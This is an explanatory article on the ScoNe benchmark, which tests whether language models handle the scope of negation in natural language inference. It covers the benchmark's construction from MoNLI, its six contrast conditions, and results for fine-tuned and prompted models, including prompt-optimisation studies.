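# The ScoNe benchmark for negation reasoning in language models

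## Negation in language inference and the MoNLI dataset of 2020

ScoNe, short for Scoped Negation, is an English-language test set that checks whether a language model can work out which words in a sentence a "not" applies to. Jingyuan Selena She, Christopher Potts, Samuel Bowman and Atticus Geiger presented it at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Most of ScoNe consists of short sentence pairs that extend Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset Geiger and Potts published with Kyle Richardson in 2020.

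MoNLI and ScoNe both use the task of natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the task to their crowdworkers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." If that caption is true, "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the first sentence entails the second. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true of the same photo, so that pair is neutral. They also used a third label, contradiction, for captions that must be false, but MoNLI and ScoNe use only entailment and neutral. About 2,500 people wrote sentences this way for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs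 and is the source of MoNLI's sentences.

Many entailments depend on a single pair of words. A racehorse is a kind of horse, so "she fell off a racehorse" entails "she fell off a horse". The reverse inference is neutral, since the horse may not be a racehorse. This relation between a specific word (a hyponym) and a more general one (a hypernym) is called lexical entailment.

Negation complicates inference because a "not" acts on only part of its sentence, called its scope. Jingyuan She and colleagues contrast "the person who was at the talk wasn't happy" with "the person who wasn't at the talk was happy". The two sentences contain exactly the same words, but moving the negation changes its scope from being happy to being at the talk.

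Researchers can get a model to do NLI in two ways. In fine-tuning, they take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on labelled pairs, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output). With in-context learning, they leave the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt. One of the ScoNe prompts asks whether it is true that if we didn't eat pizza, then we didn't eat food. The answer is no, because we may have eaten something else, such as soup. A prompt that contains only the question is called zero-shot, and one that first shows a few solved examples is called few-shot.

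### Why "not" reverses entailment

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) use the words "dance" and "move" to introduce downward monotonicity, the property they wanted to test. Dancing is a way of moving, so "dance" entails "move". Negation reverses the direction, so "not move" entails "not dance", but not the other way round. Someone who did not move cannot have danced, while someone who did not dance may have walked.

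This happens because negation replaces a group with everyone outside it. Everyone who danced also moved, so the group who danced is contained in the group who moved. Anyone who did not move also did not dance, so negation reverses the containment.

In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) state the general rule for a sentence p with a gap in it, such as "I ate some ___ for breakfast", and two nouns a and b where every a is a b, such as "apples" and "fruit". If p is upward monotone, p(a) entails p(b), so eating some apples means eating some fruit. If p is downward monotone, p(b) entails p(a), so not eating fruit means not eating apples.

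Other words besides "not" have this effect. "Every" is downward monotone in the noun right after it and upward monotone in the rest of the sentence, so "every animal ran" entails "every dog ran", and "every dog ran" entails "every dog moved". The label depends only on the operators whose scope includes the swapped noun, and two reversals cancel out. A "not" elsewhere in the sentence doesn't affect the label.

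### The construction of MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues drew a sentence at random from the SNLI training data, picked a noun in it, and looked the noun up in WordNet, a database that links English words to more general and more specific ones. They replaced the noun with one of these words only if the new word already occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence was grammatical and coherent. Each replacement gave two examples, one with the original sentence as premise and one with the roles swapped. Exactly one of the two is an entailment, so the labels are balanced. They did all this by hand, discarding pairs that sounded unnatural and correcting mistakes carried over from SNLI.

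The MoNLI paper's worked example starts with "The three children are not holding plants." Replacing "plants" with "flowers", which WordNet lists as a hyponym, gives "The three children are not holding flowers." The first sentence entails the second because flowers are plants. In the other direction the label is neutral, because children without flowers could still be holding ferns. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the labels, so the flowers sentence entails the plants sentence, and the reverse is neutral because the plants might not be flowers.

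MoNLI has 2,678 examples. The 1,202 that make up NMoNLI have the swapped noun in the scope of a "not", as in the plants and flowers example. The other 1,476 make up PMoNLI, where no reversing word covers the noun. The sentences and replacement words all come from SNLI's training data, so a model trained on SNLI cannot fail because the vocabulary or the kind of sentence is unfamiliar. A failure should come from the lexical relation or the negation.

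### Results with and without training on negation

Geiger and colleagues compared four models. CBOW, a "bag of words" baseline, pools the words of a sentence without regard to their order. BiLSTM processes the sentence word by word in both directions. ESIM, a stronger design made for NLI, also aligns the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and was first trained to fill in blanked-out words in a large body of text. The researchers trained all four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI, first without any MoNLI training and then after fine-tuning on part of NMoNLI. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

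| Model | SNLI | PMoNLI | NMoNLI | SNLI after fine-tuning | NMoNLI after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

BERT scored 2.2% on NMoNLI, where guessing between the two balanced labels would give about 50%. A score this far below chance requires consistent errors. A model that gets the relation between words such as "flowers" and "plants" right but answers as though "not" were absent would score exactly zero. Poor knowledge of the words could in principle also lower the score, but BERT scored 94.4% on PMoNLI, where the same kind of knowledge is enough. BERT therefore probably handled the nouns well and ignored the negation almost every time. The other three models also scored below chance on NMoNLI,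 though not as far below, and they were weaker than BERT on PMoNLI.

Larger models of the same type did no better. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained BERT-large and the related RoBERTa-large on SNLI, and both models scored 6.0% on a 200-example NMoNLI test set.

Geiger and colleagues attribute the failure to gaps in the training data. Only 38 examples in SNLI have negation in both the premise and the hypothesis, so a model can do very well on SNLI without learning how "not" affects entailment. When they added MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples (roughly 4% of the corpus), the results hardly changed, so a shortage of negation can't be the full explanation. They suggest that even those examples may not show the particular pattern, in which a noun becomes more general or more specific under a "not".

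A later experiment by Tan and Blanco had a similar result. Before training their models on SNLI, they trained them further on up to 1.8 million Wikipedia samples to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. The best resulting NMoNLI scores were 19.5% for BERT-large and 21.5% for RoBERTa-large, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on NMoNLI's own training examples, by contrast, gave near-perfect scores.

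That contrast doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model has learned a general rule or memorised word pairs. A model could memorise that "plants" followed by "flowers" is an entailment under "not", and do the same for every other pair. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by splitting NMoNLI so that the swapped words in the 1,002 training examples never appear as swapped words in the 200 test examples. "Person", "instrument" and "food" went into training, for instance, and "dog", "building" and "ball" into the test. Memorised pairs therefore don't help on the test set, where a model has to apply the reversal to words that were never swapped under negation in training. The test set is rather narrow, since 152 of its 200 examples involve "dog" or "building".

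All four models passed. BERT reached 90.0% on the held-out words and kept almost all of its SNLI accuracy, at 90.5%. ESIM did better on negation, with 96.2%, but its SNLI accuracy dropped from 87.9% to 56.9%, even though the authors had trained each model on different amounts of NMoNLI data and picked the version with the best average over the two tests. Only BERT learned the reversal without losing much of its general ability.

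The researchers also removed parts of the training to see where the models' knowledge of words came from. Without SNLI, BERT still reached 96.7% on the held-out words and ESIM 98.0%. When they also removed pretraining (for ESIM, pretrained word vectors), BERT fell to 62.3% and ESIM to 35.5%. Apparently, the models learn the relation between "dog" and "animal" from pretraining and learn to reverse it under negation from fine-tuning. BERT's 62.3% is a little above chance, which the researchers take as a sign that some statistical regularities in the dataset give the label away.

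The MoNLI paper treats success on held-out words as "weak" evidence that the models compute lexical relations, because correct outputs don't guarantee any particular internal structure. The paper therefore also reports experiments that intervene directly on BERT's internal state.

Prompted models fail on MoNLI less consistently than BERT did. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, zero-shot on 200 negated examples. GPT-3 got 54% right and InstructGPT 47%. Telling InstructGPT that the question required reasoning about negation lowered its score to 40%. They hypothesize that InstructGPT relates dogs to animals correctly but wrongly applies the same relation to negated sentences, treating not owning a dog as entailing not owning an animal. ChatGPT's explanation of one of its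 wrong answers fits this hypothesis. But a model that always made this mistake would score near zero, as BERT did, so the hypothesis can explain only some of the errors. The small Llama models that Tan and Blanco prompted also scored close to chance, at 43.5% and 48.5%.

### What MoNLI could not test

In MoNLI, "not" is either absent or has the swapped noun in its scope, so a model doesn't need to track its position. Geiger and colleagues describe a procedure that solves the dataset perfectly by finding the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the example contains "not". CBOW, a bag-of-words model, can't represent scope (it would treat the two sentences about the talk as identical), but it still got 95.5% on the held-out words. The fine-tuning test used only NMoNLI, where every example calls for a reversal, so a model could pass it without detecting the "not".

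A smaller problem is that, as She and colleagues point out, the PMoNLI examples are not the NMoNLI examples with the negation removed. A difference between the scores on the two halves of the dataset therefore reflects different sentences as well as the presence of "not".

Other benchmarks available by 2022 did not fill the gap, because negation hardly mattered in many of them. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight popular corpora and counted a negation as important only if removing it would change the correct answer. In QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question, 97.7% of the negations they examined were unimportant, so a model can ignore nearly all of them with little effect on its score. The share was 63% in a set of film reviews and 45.1% in a set of commonsense questions. On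 the few QNLI examples with important negations, RoBERTa's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.67, compared with 0.92 on those with unimportant ones.

Some test sets did target the scope of negation. NaN-NLI, from 2022, has 258 pairs built around negations that cover only part of a sentence. For example, "Not the first time that they pulled that off" implies that they did pull it off. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) still groups NaN-NLI with MoNLI and ScoNe as a controlled test of negation.

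CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is much larger, with 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. Crowdworkers rewrote each passage three times, once to paraphrase the negated statement, once to change the scope of the negation and once to undo the negation. The scope edits changed the answer to 70.6% of the questions, so a model that overlooks scope will often answer wrongly. The best model answered 42% of questions correctly across all versions of the passage, compared with 81% for people.

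However, CondaQA's questions also require knowledge of psychology, social norms or cause and effect, and the crowdworkers could alter other parts of a passage to keep it coherent. A wrong answer may therefore have little to do with the negation. For tighter control, She et al. turned each NMoNLI example into a set of six, with the same noun swap appearing both inside and outside the scope of a negation.

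## The six-condition design and the fine-tuned models of 2023

The main part of ScoNe, ScoNe-NLI, consists of 1,202 contrast sets, which are groups of near-identical examples that differ only in the feature under test. Each set has six premise-hypothesis pairs with the same noun swap, but the pairs differ in how many negations they contain and whether the swapped noun is in the negations' scope.

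### Six versions of one inference

One set is about a cowboy at a competition. The premise always mentions a horse, and the hypothesis has a racehorse instead.

With no negation, the cowboy simply fell off a horse. The pair is neutral, because the horse may not have been a racehorse.

In the "one not scoped" condition, the cowboy "did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse". The "not" applies to his fear. He still fell off a horse of an unspecified kind, so the pair remains neutral.

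In "two not scoped", he is a cowboy "who was not very old" and "was not proud that he fell off a horse". The first "not" applies only to his age. The fall is grammatically part of what the second "not" negates, but *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) points out that grammar alone doesn't always settle where a negation's scope ends. The cowboy fell whether or not he was proud of it, so the fall is outside the scope and the pair is neutral.

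In the "one scoped" condition, the cowboy did not fall off a horse. He can't have fallen off a racehorse either, so the label changes to entailment.

In the "one scoped, one not scoped" condition, he "did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important". The extra "not" applies only to the clause about the competition, so the pair is again an entailment.

The last condition, "two scoped", has the premise "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse". On its own, the inner clause would mean that he stayed on. "There is no way that" rules this out, so he must have fallen. She et al. write in their notes to the dataset that one negation has the noun in its scope, and the other has the first negation in its scope and cancels it. The "not" reverses the direction of entailment and the outer negation reverses it back, so the pair is neutral, as it was with no negation.

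As in MoNLI, every noun swap also appears in the other direction, so the cowboy set has a counterpart in which "racehorse" becomes "horse" and all six labels are reversed. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50% on every condition.

### The exclusive-or rule and the strategies that break it

In all six conditions, the correct label is the one the pair would have without negation, reversed if exactly one of the two possible negations is scoped. Logicians call this condition an exclusive or. Negations that are not scoped do not affect the label.

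She et al. wrote two short programs that follow the rule and two that use faulty shortcuts. One shortcut ignores negation and uses only the two nouns. The other counts the negations and reverses the label if there is exactly one, whatever its scope. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that each shortcut would reach if a model handled every noun correctly. It also includes the procedure that solves MoNLI by reversing the label whenever the sentence contains a negation.

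| Condition | Scoped negations | Label, horse to racehorse | Ignoring negation | Counting negations | Reversing at any negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No negation | 0 | neutral | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One not scoped | 0 | neutral | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two not scoped | 0 | neutral | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Two scoped | 2 | neutral | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One scoped | 1 | entailment | 0 | 100 | 100 |
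| One scoped, one not scoped | 1 | entailment | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | | | 67 | 67 | 50 |

Counting negations gives the wrong label for the fearless cowboy example, which contains one "not" but should keep its label. It also fails on the unimportant competition example, which contains two but should have its label reversed. It gets "two scoped" right, but only because it never reverses a label when there are two negations, scoped or not.

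Ignoring negation and counting negations both average 67%, so the average can't distinguish them. The models that Tan and Blanco trained on SNLI alone averaged 62.8% and 64.4% on ScoNe-NLI, which would fit either strategy. But they scored 6.0% on NMoNLI, the "one scoped" condition, where counting would score 100% and ignoring negation would score zero, so they were ignoring negation.

### How She and colleagues built the set

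Each condition has 1,202 pairs, for a total of 7,212. The "one scoped" pairs are the NMoNLI examples, and She et al. wrote the other five versions based on them. They also had to write the version without negation because PMoNLI's sentences don't match those in NMoNLI.

Moving a negation sometimes meant changing the swapped words as well. In one NMoNLI pair, the premise says "a man is not tossing anything" and the hypothesis says he is not tossing socks. In the version without a scoped negation, the premise begins "a man not here is tossing something", because "is tossing anything" would be odd English. The label changes to neutral, since the man may be tossing something other than socks.

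The training and test sets follow MoNLI's split, so they share no swapped nouns. Each condition has 1,002 training pairs and 200 test pairs, so the dataset card for the five new conditions lists 5,010 training and 1,000 test examples.

### Results for each mix of training data

The fine-tuning experiments used public versions of two transformers related to BERT, DeBERTa-v3-base and RoBERTa-large, that already had general NLI training. For NLI, DeBERTa had been trained on MNLI, Fever-NLI (based on fact-checking) and Adversarial NLI (which people wrote to fool existing models). RoBERTa had been trained only on MNLI, although the paper's results table labels both models MAF-NLI.

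She and her colleagues tested both models as they were and after further fine-tuning on several datasets. Besides MoNLI and ScoNe-NLI, they used MED, a partly crowdsourced collection of monotonicity inferences, and Neg-NLI, which consists of pairs from SNLI, MNLI and a smaller corpus with negations added by hand. They trained for ten passes over the data with the same settings every time. The scores below are percentages, and the last column is the plain average of the six conditions.

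| Model and added training | No negation | One not scoped | Two not scoped | Two scoped | One scoped | One scoped, one not scoped | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, none | 82.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 58.4 |
| DeBERTa, Neg-NLI | 91.3 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 66.5 |
| DeBERTa, MED | 84.8 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 58.9 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 84.3 |
| DeBERTa, MoNLI | 96.2 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 8.9 | 100 | 100 | 82.0 |
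| DeBERTa, MoNLI and ScoNe-NLI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, none | 96.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Neg-NLI | 93.1 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 73.2 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, MED | 85.1 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
| RoBERTa, MoNLI | 85.4 | 100 | 100 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81.7 |
| RoBERTa, MoNLI and ScoNe-NLI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

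(Some scores, such as 96.2 and 8.9, are impossible with exactly 200 test pairs, where every pair is worth half a point. At least some of the figures for "no negation" and "two scoped" must therefore rest on a different number of pairs.)

With only general NLI training, both models scored 3% to 5% where exactly one negation is scoped and at least 81.5% in the other conditions. A model that ignored negation would score about the same, and RoBERTa's scores fit this pattern especially well. On "two scoped", a model that ignores both negations gives the same answers as one that cancels them, so the scores of 91.0% and 96.5% don't by themselves show skill with double negation. Given the scores on single negations, it is much more likely that the models ignored both.

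Training on Neg-NLI helped only a little. Scores on single scoped negations rose but stayed well below the 50% expected from guessing, and scores on "two scoped" fell. For RoBERTa, the gains and losses offset each other almost exactly, so its average stayed at 65.8%. The weak effect may have the same cause as the failures in 2020, which is that the training data had too few examples with a noun swapped under negation.

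Training on MED, a monotonicity dataset, helped much more. DeBERTa reached 99.5% and 97.0% on the two conditions with exactly one scoped negation, and RoBERTa reached 85.5% and 81.5%. On "two scoped", however, DeBERTa scored 58.9% and RoBERTa 44.6%, neither far from chance.

Training on MoNLI produced the most lopsided results. Both models got every pair with exactly one scoped negation right and nearly every pair with two scoped negations wrong. She et al. conclude that DeBERTa "systematically fails" after training on existing datasets, even those that focus on negation. No training mix without ScoNe-NLI does well on all six conditions, but different mixes fail on different conditions, and after MoNLI training almost all of the error is in the condition with two scoped negations.

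### Why training on MoNLI leaves double negation unsolved

The MoNLI-trained models behave as if any scoped negation reverses the label, whether there are one or two. This rule is an inclusive or, while the correct rule is an exclusive or. A model that followed the inclusive rule perfectly would score zero on "two scoped" and 100% on the other five conditions, for an average of 83%. The actual averages were 82.0% and 81.7%.

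The models did not learn to reverse the answer at every negation, though that rule would have been enough for MoNLI. It scores zero on "one not scoped" and "two not scoped", where DeBERTa got 87.5% and 99.5% and RoBERTa got 100% on both. Every "not" in MoNLI covers the swapped noun, so the models can't have learned this distinction directly from that dataset. Presumably they had already learned something about scope in earlier training, and learned from MoNLI to use it in this task.

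The inclusive or is an inference from the scores, and another explanation fits them equally well. The outer negation in "two scoped" pairs often looks unlike the "not" in MoNLI. Besides "There is no way that", the training sentences have openings such as "It is a lie that" and "It is untrue that". A model might fail to treat these phrases as negations, respond only to the "not" next to the verb, and reverse the label. Its scores would be the same as those of a model that detects both negations but doesn't treat them as canceling.

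A sentence such as "There is no way that the cowboy fell off a horse" would distinguish between the two explanations. The outer negation is the only one in the sentence, so a model with the inclusive-or rule would correctly reverse the label, while a model that ignores "there is no way" would not. ScoNe-NLI has no such condition because all its "one scoped" pairs come from NMoNLI.

### What the perfect scores show

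After training on both MoNLI and ScoNe-NLI, DeBERTa and RoBERTa got 100% in all six conditions. She et al. take this as evidence that DeBERTa can learn to reason about negation and apply what it has learned to new words. Tan and Blanco also reported near-perfect scores in 2026.

The design rules out several simpler explanations. The same two nouns, in the same order, have one label in four conditions and the opposite label in the other two, so knowing the nouns isn't enough. Counting negations isn't enough either, and the models couldn't have memorised the word pairs because the test nouns were new. They must therefore have used the wording around the nouns.

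How far their use of that wording generalizes is less clear, because many of the contrast sets are near-copies of each other. The cowboy sentence appears with eight kinds of horse, including a mare, a bronco and a palomino, and each swap runs in both directions, which gives 16 of the 1,202 sets. In all 16, the "two scoped" version begins "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off". Slips such as "the man owns a animal" suggest that many of the nouns were inserted mechanically.

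The test set is even more repetitive. MoNLI's split has 27 groups of training words but only six groups of test words. Of the 200 test swaps, 96 come from two original sentences, one about a man who does not own a dog and one about a girl who will not get a stuffed dog as a gift. A model that handles "the man does not own a dog and does not own a cat" correctly for poodles will probably do so for terriers too. The 200 pairs in a condition therefore test knowledge of dog breeds repeatedly but test the placement of negation in only a handful of sentences. A stricter split would keep some placements of negation out of the training data, as the present one does with nouns.

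ScoNe-NLI has no sentences with only an outer negation, so a sentence that opens with a phrase like "It is untrue that" also contains a later "not". A fine-tuned model could therefore learn that such an opening leaves the label unchanged, without learning that two reversals cancel, and lose no points for it.

She et al. report only ScoNe-NLI scores for their fine-tuned models, so it is also unclear whether DeBERTa and RoBERTa lost some of their general NLI ability, as ESIM did in 2020.

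### Limits the authors acknowledge

ScoNe is only in English, which She and colleagues consider its main limitation. English mostly negates a sentence with a separate word, while other languages may use, for example, a verb suffix. The researchers would expect quite different results in those languages.

Even within English, the dataset covers a small part of negation. It tests negation only in combination with lexical entailment, and it mostly uses "not". *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* reports that "not" accounts for 57% of negations, so it is a sensible place to start. But Tan and Blanco list 214 English negation cues, including "unable", "without" and "no longer", and a model that handles "not" correctly may still mishandle many of them.

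ScoNe may also have inherited problems from SNLI, the source of its sentences. Researchers have found social biases in SNLI, as well as artefacts (accidental patterns that let a model guess the label without doing the inference). The contrast sets guard against patterns in the swapped nouns, but not against accidental differences in phrasing between the six conditions. The ScoNe paper presents the benchmark as a diagnostic tool for controlled experiments and advises against using it uncritically in real-world applications, for which it has not been audited.

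## Prompted models from InstructGPT to 2026

DeBERTa and RoBERTa solved ScoNe-NLI only after training on thousands of labelled pairs. In January 2023, She and colleagues tested whether a model could do the task from a prompt alone. They used text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, and set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to 0.

### Six prompts, each with and without examples

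The researchers wrote six prompts and ran each one zero-shot and few-shot. The Conditional Truth prompt joins the two sentences into an "if... then" statement and asks whether it is true. The Hypothesis Question prompt asks the model to assume the premise and then decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true. The Structured prompt labels the two sentences and leaves a space for the answer. The Reasoning prompt requires the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought). The researchers counted any answer containing "yes" as entailment.

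The best result came from text-davinci-003 with the few-shot Reasoning prompt. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a model that handles all the nouns correctly but ignores negation.

| Condition | text-davinci-003, few-shot Reasoning | Ignoring negation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No negation | 99 | 100 |
| One not scoped | 97 | 100 |
| Two not scoped | 98 | 100 |
| Two scoped | 89 | 100 |
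| One scoped | 69 | 0 |
| One scoped, one not scoped | 43 | 0 |
| Average | 82 | 67 |

(The paper's text gives 48% for the last condition, but only the 43% in its results table fits the stated average.)

The model averaged 96% where negation leaves the label unchanged, but only 56% where negation reverses it. It took some account of negation, since ignoring it altogether would have produced scores close to zero on the last two conditions. On sentences like the one about the cowboy and the unimportant competition, it did slightly worse than guessing.

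The Reasoning prompt also helped the model considerably, because its solved examples came from the same condition as the test item. Before a "two scoped" question, for example, the model read worked solutions to other "two scoped" questions, so it could follow their pattern without recognising which kind of sentence it was dealing with. Someone using the model on ordinary text couldn't choose the examples this way, so 82% is probably an optimistic estimate. The 43% is also a worse result given this help.

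### How far the scores depend on the prompt

With the zero-shot Hypothesis Question prompt, text-davinci-003 averaged 64%, 18 points below its best result. Solved examples didn't always help. With the Conditional Truth prompt, they lowered accuracy on "one scoped" from 66% to 36%. A score that far below chance suggests the examples led the model to ignore the "not" more often.

The Structured prompt scored exactly 50% in every condition, but this may have little to do with negation. The prompt's solved examples use the answers "entailment" and "neutral". A model that copied these answers would never write "yes", so the scoring rule would count all its answers as neutral. It would then score 50% however well it understood the sentences.

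With the Reasoning prompt, the older text-davinci-002 beat text-davinci-003 on the two hardest conditions. It was also slightly ahead overall on the zero-shot Hypothesis Question prompt, at 66% to 64%. The comparison is therefore less clear than She et al. suggest when they describe text-davinci-002 as uniformly worse.

These scores support the paper's narrower finding that most prompting strategies failed, including step-by-step reasoning, but they don't provide a single measure of how well InstructGPT understood negation.

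### Negation in unfinished stories

InstructGPT might have failed because it couldn't handle negation, or because NLI questions are an odd kind of text that it had rarely seen. To separate these explanations, She et al. wrote ScoNe-NLG, which has 74 sets of three unfinished stories for the model to continue in a way that makes sense.

In one set, Glen learns that his new high school requires a calculus course. In the first version he is a fan of learning math, so he should be pleased. In the second he is not a fan, so he should be unhappy. In the third he is not just a fan but obsessive. This negation doesn't deny that he likes math, so he should again be pleased. A model that ignored negation would get the second version wrong, and one that treated every "not" the same way would get the third wrong.

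The authors judged the continuations by hand and found that text-davinci-003 got 92% right zero-shot and 95% few-shot. They concluded that the model can reason about negation but struggles to do so on NLI examples, which lie "outside of its core pretraining regime".

The small size of the test can't explain the difference. With 222 stories, 92% accuracy means at most 18 mistakes. Even if all 18 were on the 74 stories with a scoped negation, the model would still have got 76% of those right. The same calculation gives at least 84% for few-shot prompting. The model's best "one scoped" result on ScoNe-NLI, with help from matching examples, was 69%.

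However, ScoNe-NLG has no stories with two negations, so it has no counterpart to the condition where the model scored 43%. Its scoring is also more lenient, because a story can have many coherent continuations while an NLI question has one correct answer. A noncommittal continuation, such as Glen signing up for the course, could fit more than one version of the story.

A more serious problem is that the stories don't require the inference that makes ScoNe-NLI difficult. "Not a fan" is a common way to express dislike, and "obsessive" shows Glen's feelings in the third version. The model only has to work out his attitude and continue the story to match. It doesn't have to reverse the relation between a specific word and a general one, as it must to infer that a man without a dog has no poodle.

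ScoNe-NLG is good evidence that text-davinci-003 usually handled "not" and its scope correctly in ordinary prose. It is weaker evidence that the NLI format caused the model's failures on ScoNe-NLI, because ScoNe-NLG changed the required inference as well as the format. A story that kept the ScoNe-NLI inference could test the effect of format separately. For example, if Glen does not own a dog and a neighbour asks to borrow his poodle, a sensible continuation requires inferring that Glen has no poodle, which depends on the same reversal of entailment as in ScoNe-NLI.

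### ScoNe as a test for automatic prompt-writing

Because the scores depended so much on the prompt, ScoNe became a useful test for software that searches for better prompts. One example is DSPy, in which the user specifies a task and a way of scoring answers, and an optimiser chooses the instructions and examples. *DSPy7 Image* is an online copy of a notebook that applies DSPy to ScoNe. LangChain's tutorial *Bootstrap Few-shot Prompting with LangSmith* covers a similar exercise and cites as its inspiration a ScoNe example by Christopher Potts, probably the same notebook.

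The notebook uses GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) with a chain-of-thought prompt that asks whether "we can logically conclude" the hypothesis from the premise. Without examples, GPT-3.5 got 100 of the 200 "one scoped" test pairs right, no better than guessing.

GPT-3.5 wasn't good at writing worked examples for itself, so the notebook has GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 reasons through some training pairs, and the software keeps the reasoning only where the final answer is correct. The software then assembles several prompts with up to eight examples each and tests them on 50 other training pairs drawn from all six conditions. These prompts scored between 46% and 74%. With the best of them, GPT-3.5 got 171 of the 200 test pairs right, or 85.5%. The search took fewer than 50 calls to GPT-4.

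This is a large improvement on pairs where exactly one negation matters, and well above the 69% that text-davinci-003 reached in the same condition. The model's weights never changed, so GPT-3.5 must already have had most of the ability it needed. But the notebook reports test results for only one condition, and scores on the other five could be considerably lower. Four of the eight examples in the winning prompt are themselves "one scoped" pairs, and the same prompt scored only 74% on the mixed set, even though it was chosen from 13 candidates for having the best score there.

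In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues introduced MIPRO, a DSPy optimiser that searches for instructions and examples together. They tested it on seven tasks, including ScoNe, where they used all six conditions and Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, again with chain of thought. The model scored 69.1% on the 1,200 test pairs with the original prompt and 79.4% with MIPRO's prompts, averaged over five runs. Searching for instructions alone gave between 71.5% and 76.1%, and searching for examples alone gave 75.4% or 77.4%, depending on the search method.

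The study gives no scores by condition, so the improvement is hard to interpret. A model could average 79.4% by getting every pair right in the four easier conditions and only 38% right in the two hard ones. Llama-3-8B may therefore have remained below chance on the sentences where negation matters most.

The original prompt also scored higher on the test pairs (69.1%) than on the training pairs (57.0%). It had not yet been adapted to either set, so the test pairs must be easier for this model, perhaps because so many of them vary a few simple sentences about dogs. Results on the test set may therefore overstate how well a prompt works on other sentences.

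Some of the improvement had no obvious connection with negation. In one run that searched only for instructions, the best one was a scenario in which a detective at a crime scene sees a suspect wearing gloves, followed by the question of whether the model could infer that the suspect was guilty. It raised the training score from 57.0% to 65.4%, although it explained nothing about scope or about specific and general words. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that such odd instructions may work as a kind of solved example. A better score after prompt optimisation therefore does not show that the prompt taught the model a rule.

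*LangProBe* (Tan, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) included ScoNe in a much larger comparison of prompting methods across six models, among them GPT-4o, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Averaged over seven datasets, including ScoNe, the smaller GPT-4o-mini with the best combination of methods scored 11.68% higher than GPT-4o with a plain prompt, at half the cost. The paper reports ScoNe's own results only in charts of performance against cost or in averages over models, with no breakdown by condition, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o or o1-mini could handle scoped negation.

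### Fine-tuned and small prompted models in 2026

Tan and Blanco used ScoNe again in their September 2026 study of affixal negation, which is expressed by a prefix or suffix, as in "unable" or "careless". Their extra training on predicting negation barely affected models fine-tuned on SNLI, raising the average ScoNe-NLI score by at most 1.8 points for BERT-large and 0.2 for RoBERTa-large. When fine-tuned on ScoNe-NLI itself, even without the extra training, BERT-large scored between 93.5% and 98.5% on the six conditions and RoBERTa-large between 97.5% and 100%.

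They also prompted three small open models, zero-shot and without step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B scored 50.0% and 49.2% on ScoNe-NLI, and the extra training raised neither above 51.2%. Llama-3.2-3B improved much more, from 53.4% to 64.4% after training on affixal negation. Training on single words such as "not" raised it only to 61.4%, even though ScoNe mostly uses "not".

Tan and Blanco suggest that models already handle single-word negation fairly well and that the affixal training data are more varied. A simpler explanation is that the model may partly have learned to answer in the right format, since both the extra training and the ScoNe prompt use yes-or-no questions. To check whether more training helps in general, Tan and Blanco ran a control with training text that contained no negation, but only on two other benchmarks. On one of them, the multiple-choice test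 NeQA, the control raised Llama-3.2-3B from 63% to 67%, so at least some of the benefit there did not come from negation.

The affixal training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on the 200 NMoNLI test pairs, which make up ScoNe's "one scoped" condition, only from 48.5% to 50.0%. The NMoNLI and ScoNe-NLI prompts differ in wording, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but most of the model's 11-point gain on ScoNe-NLI probably came from other conditions.

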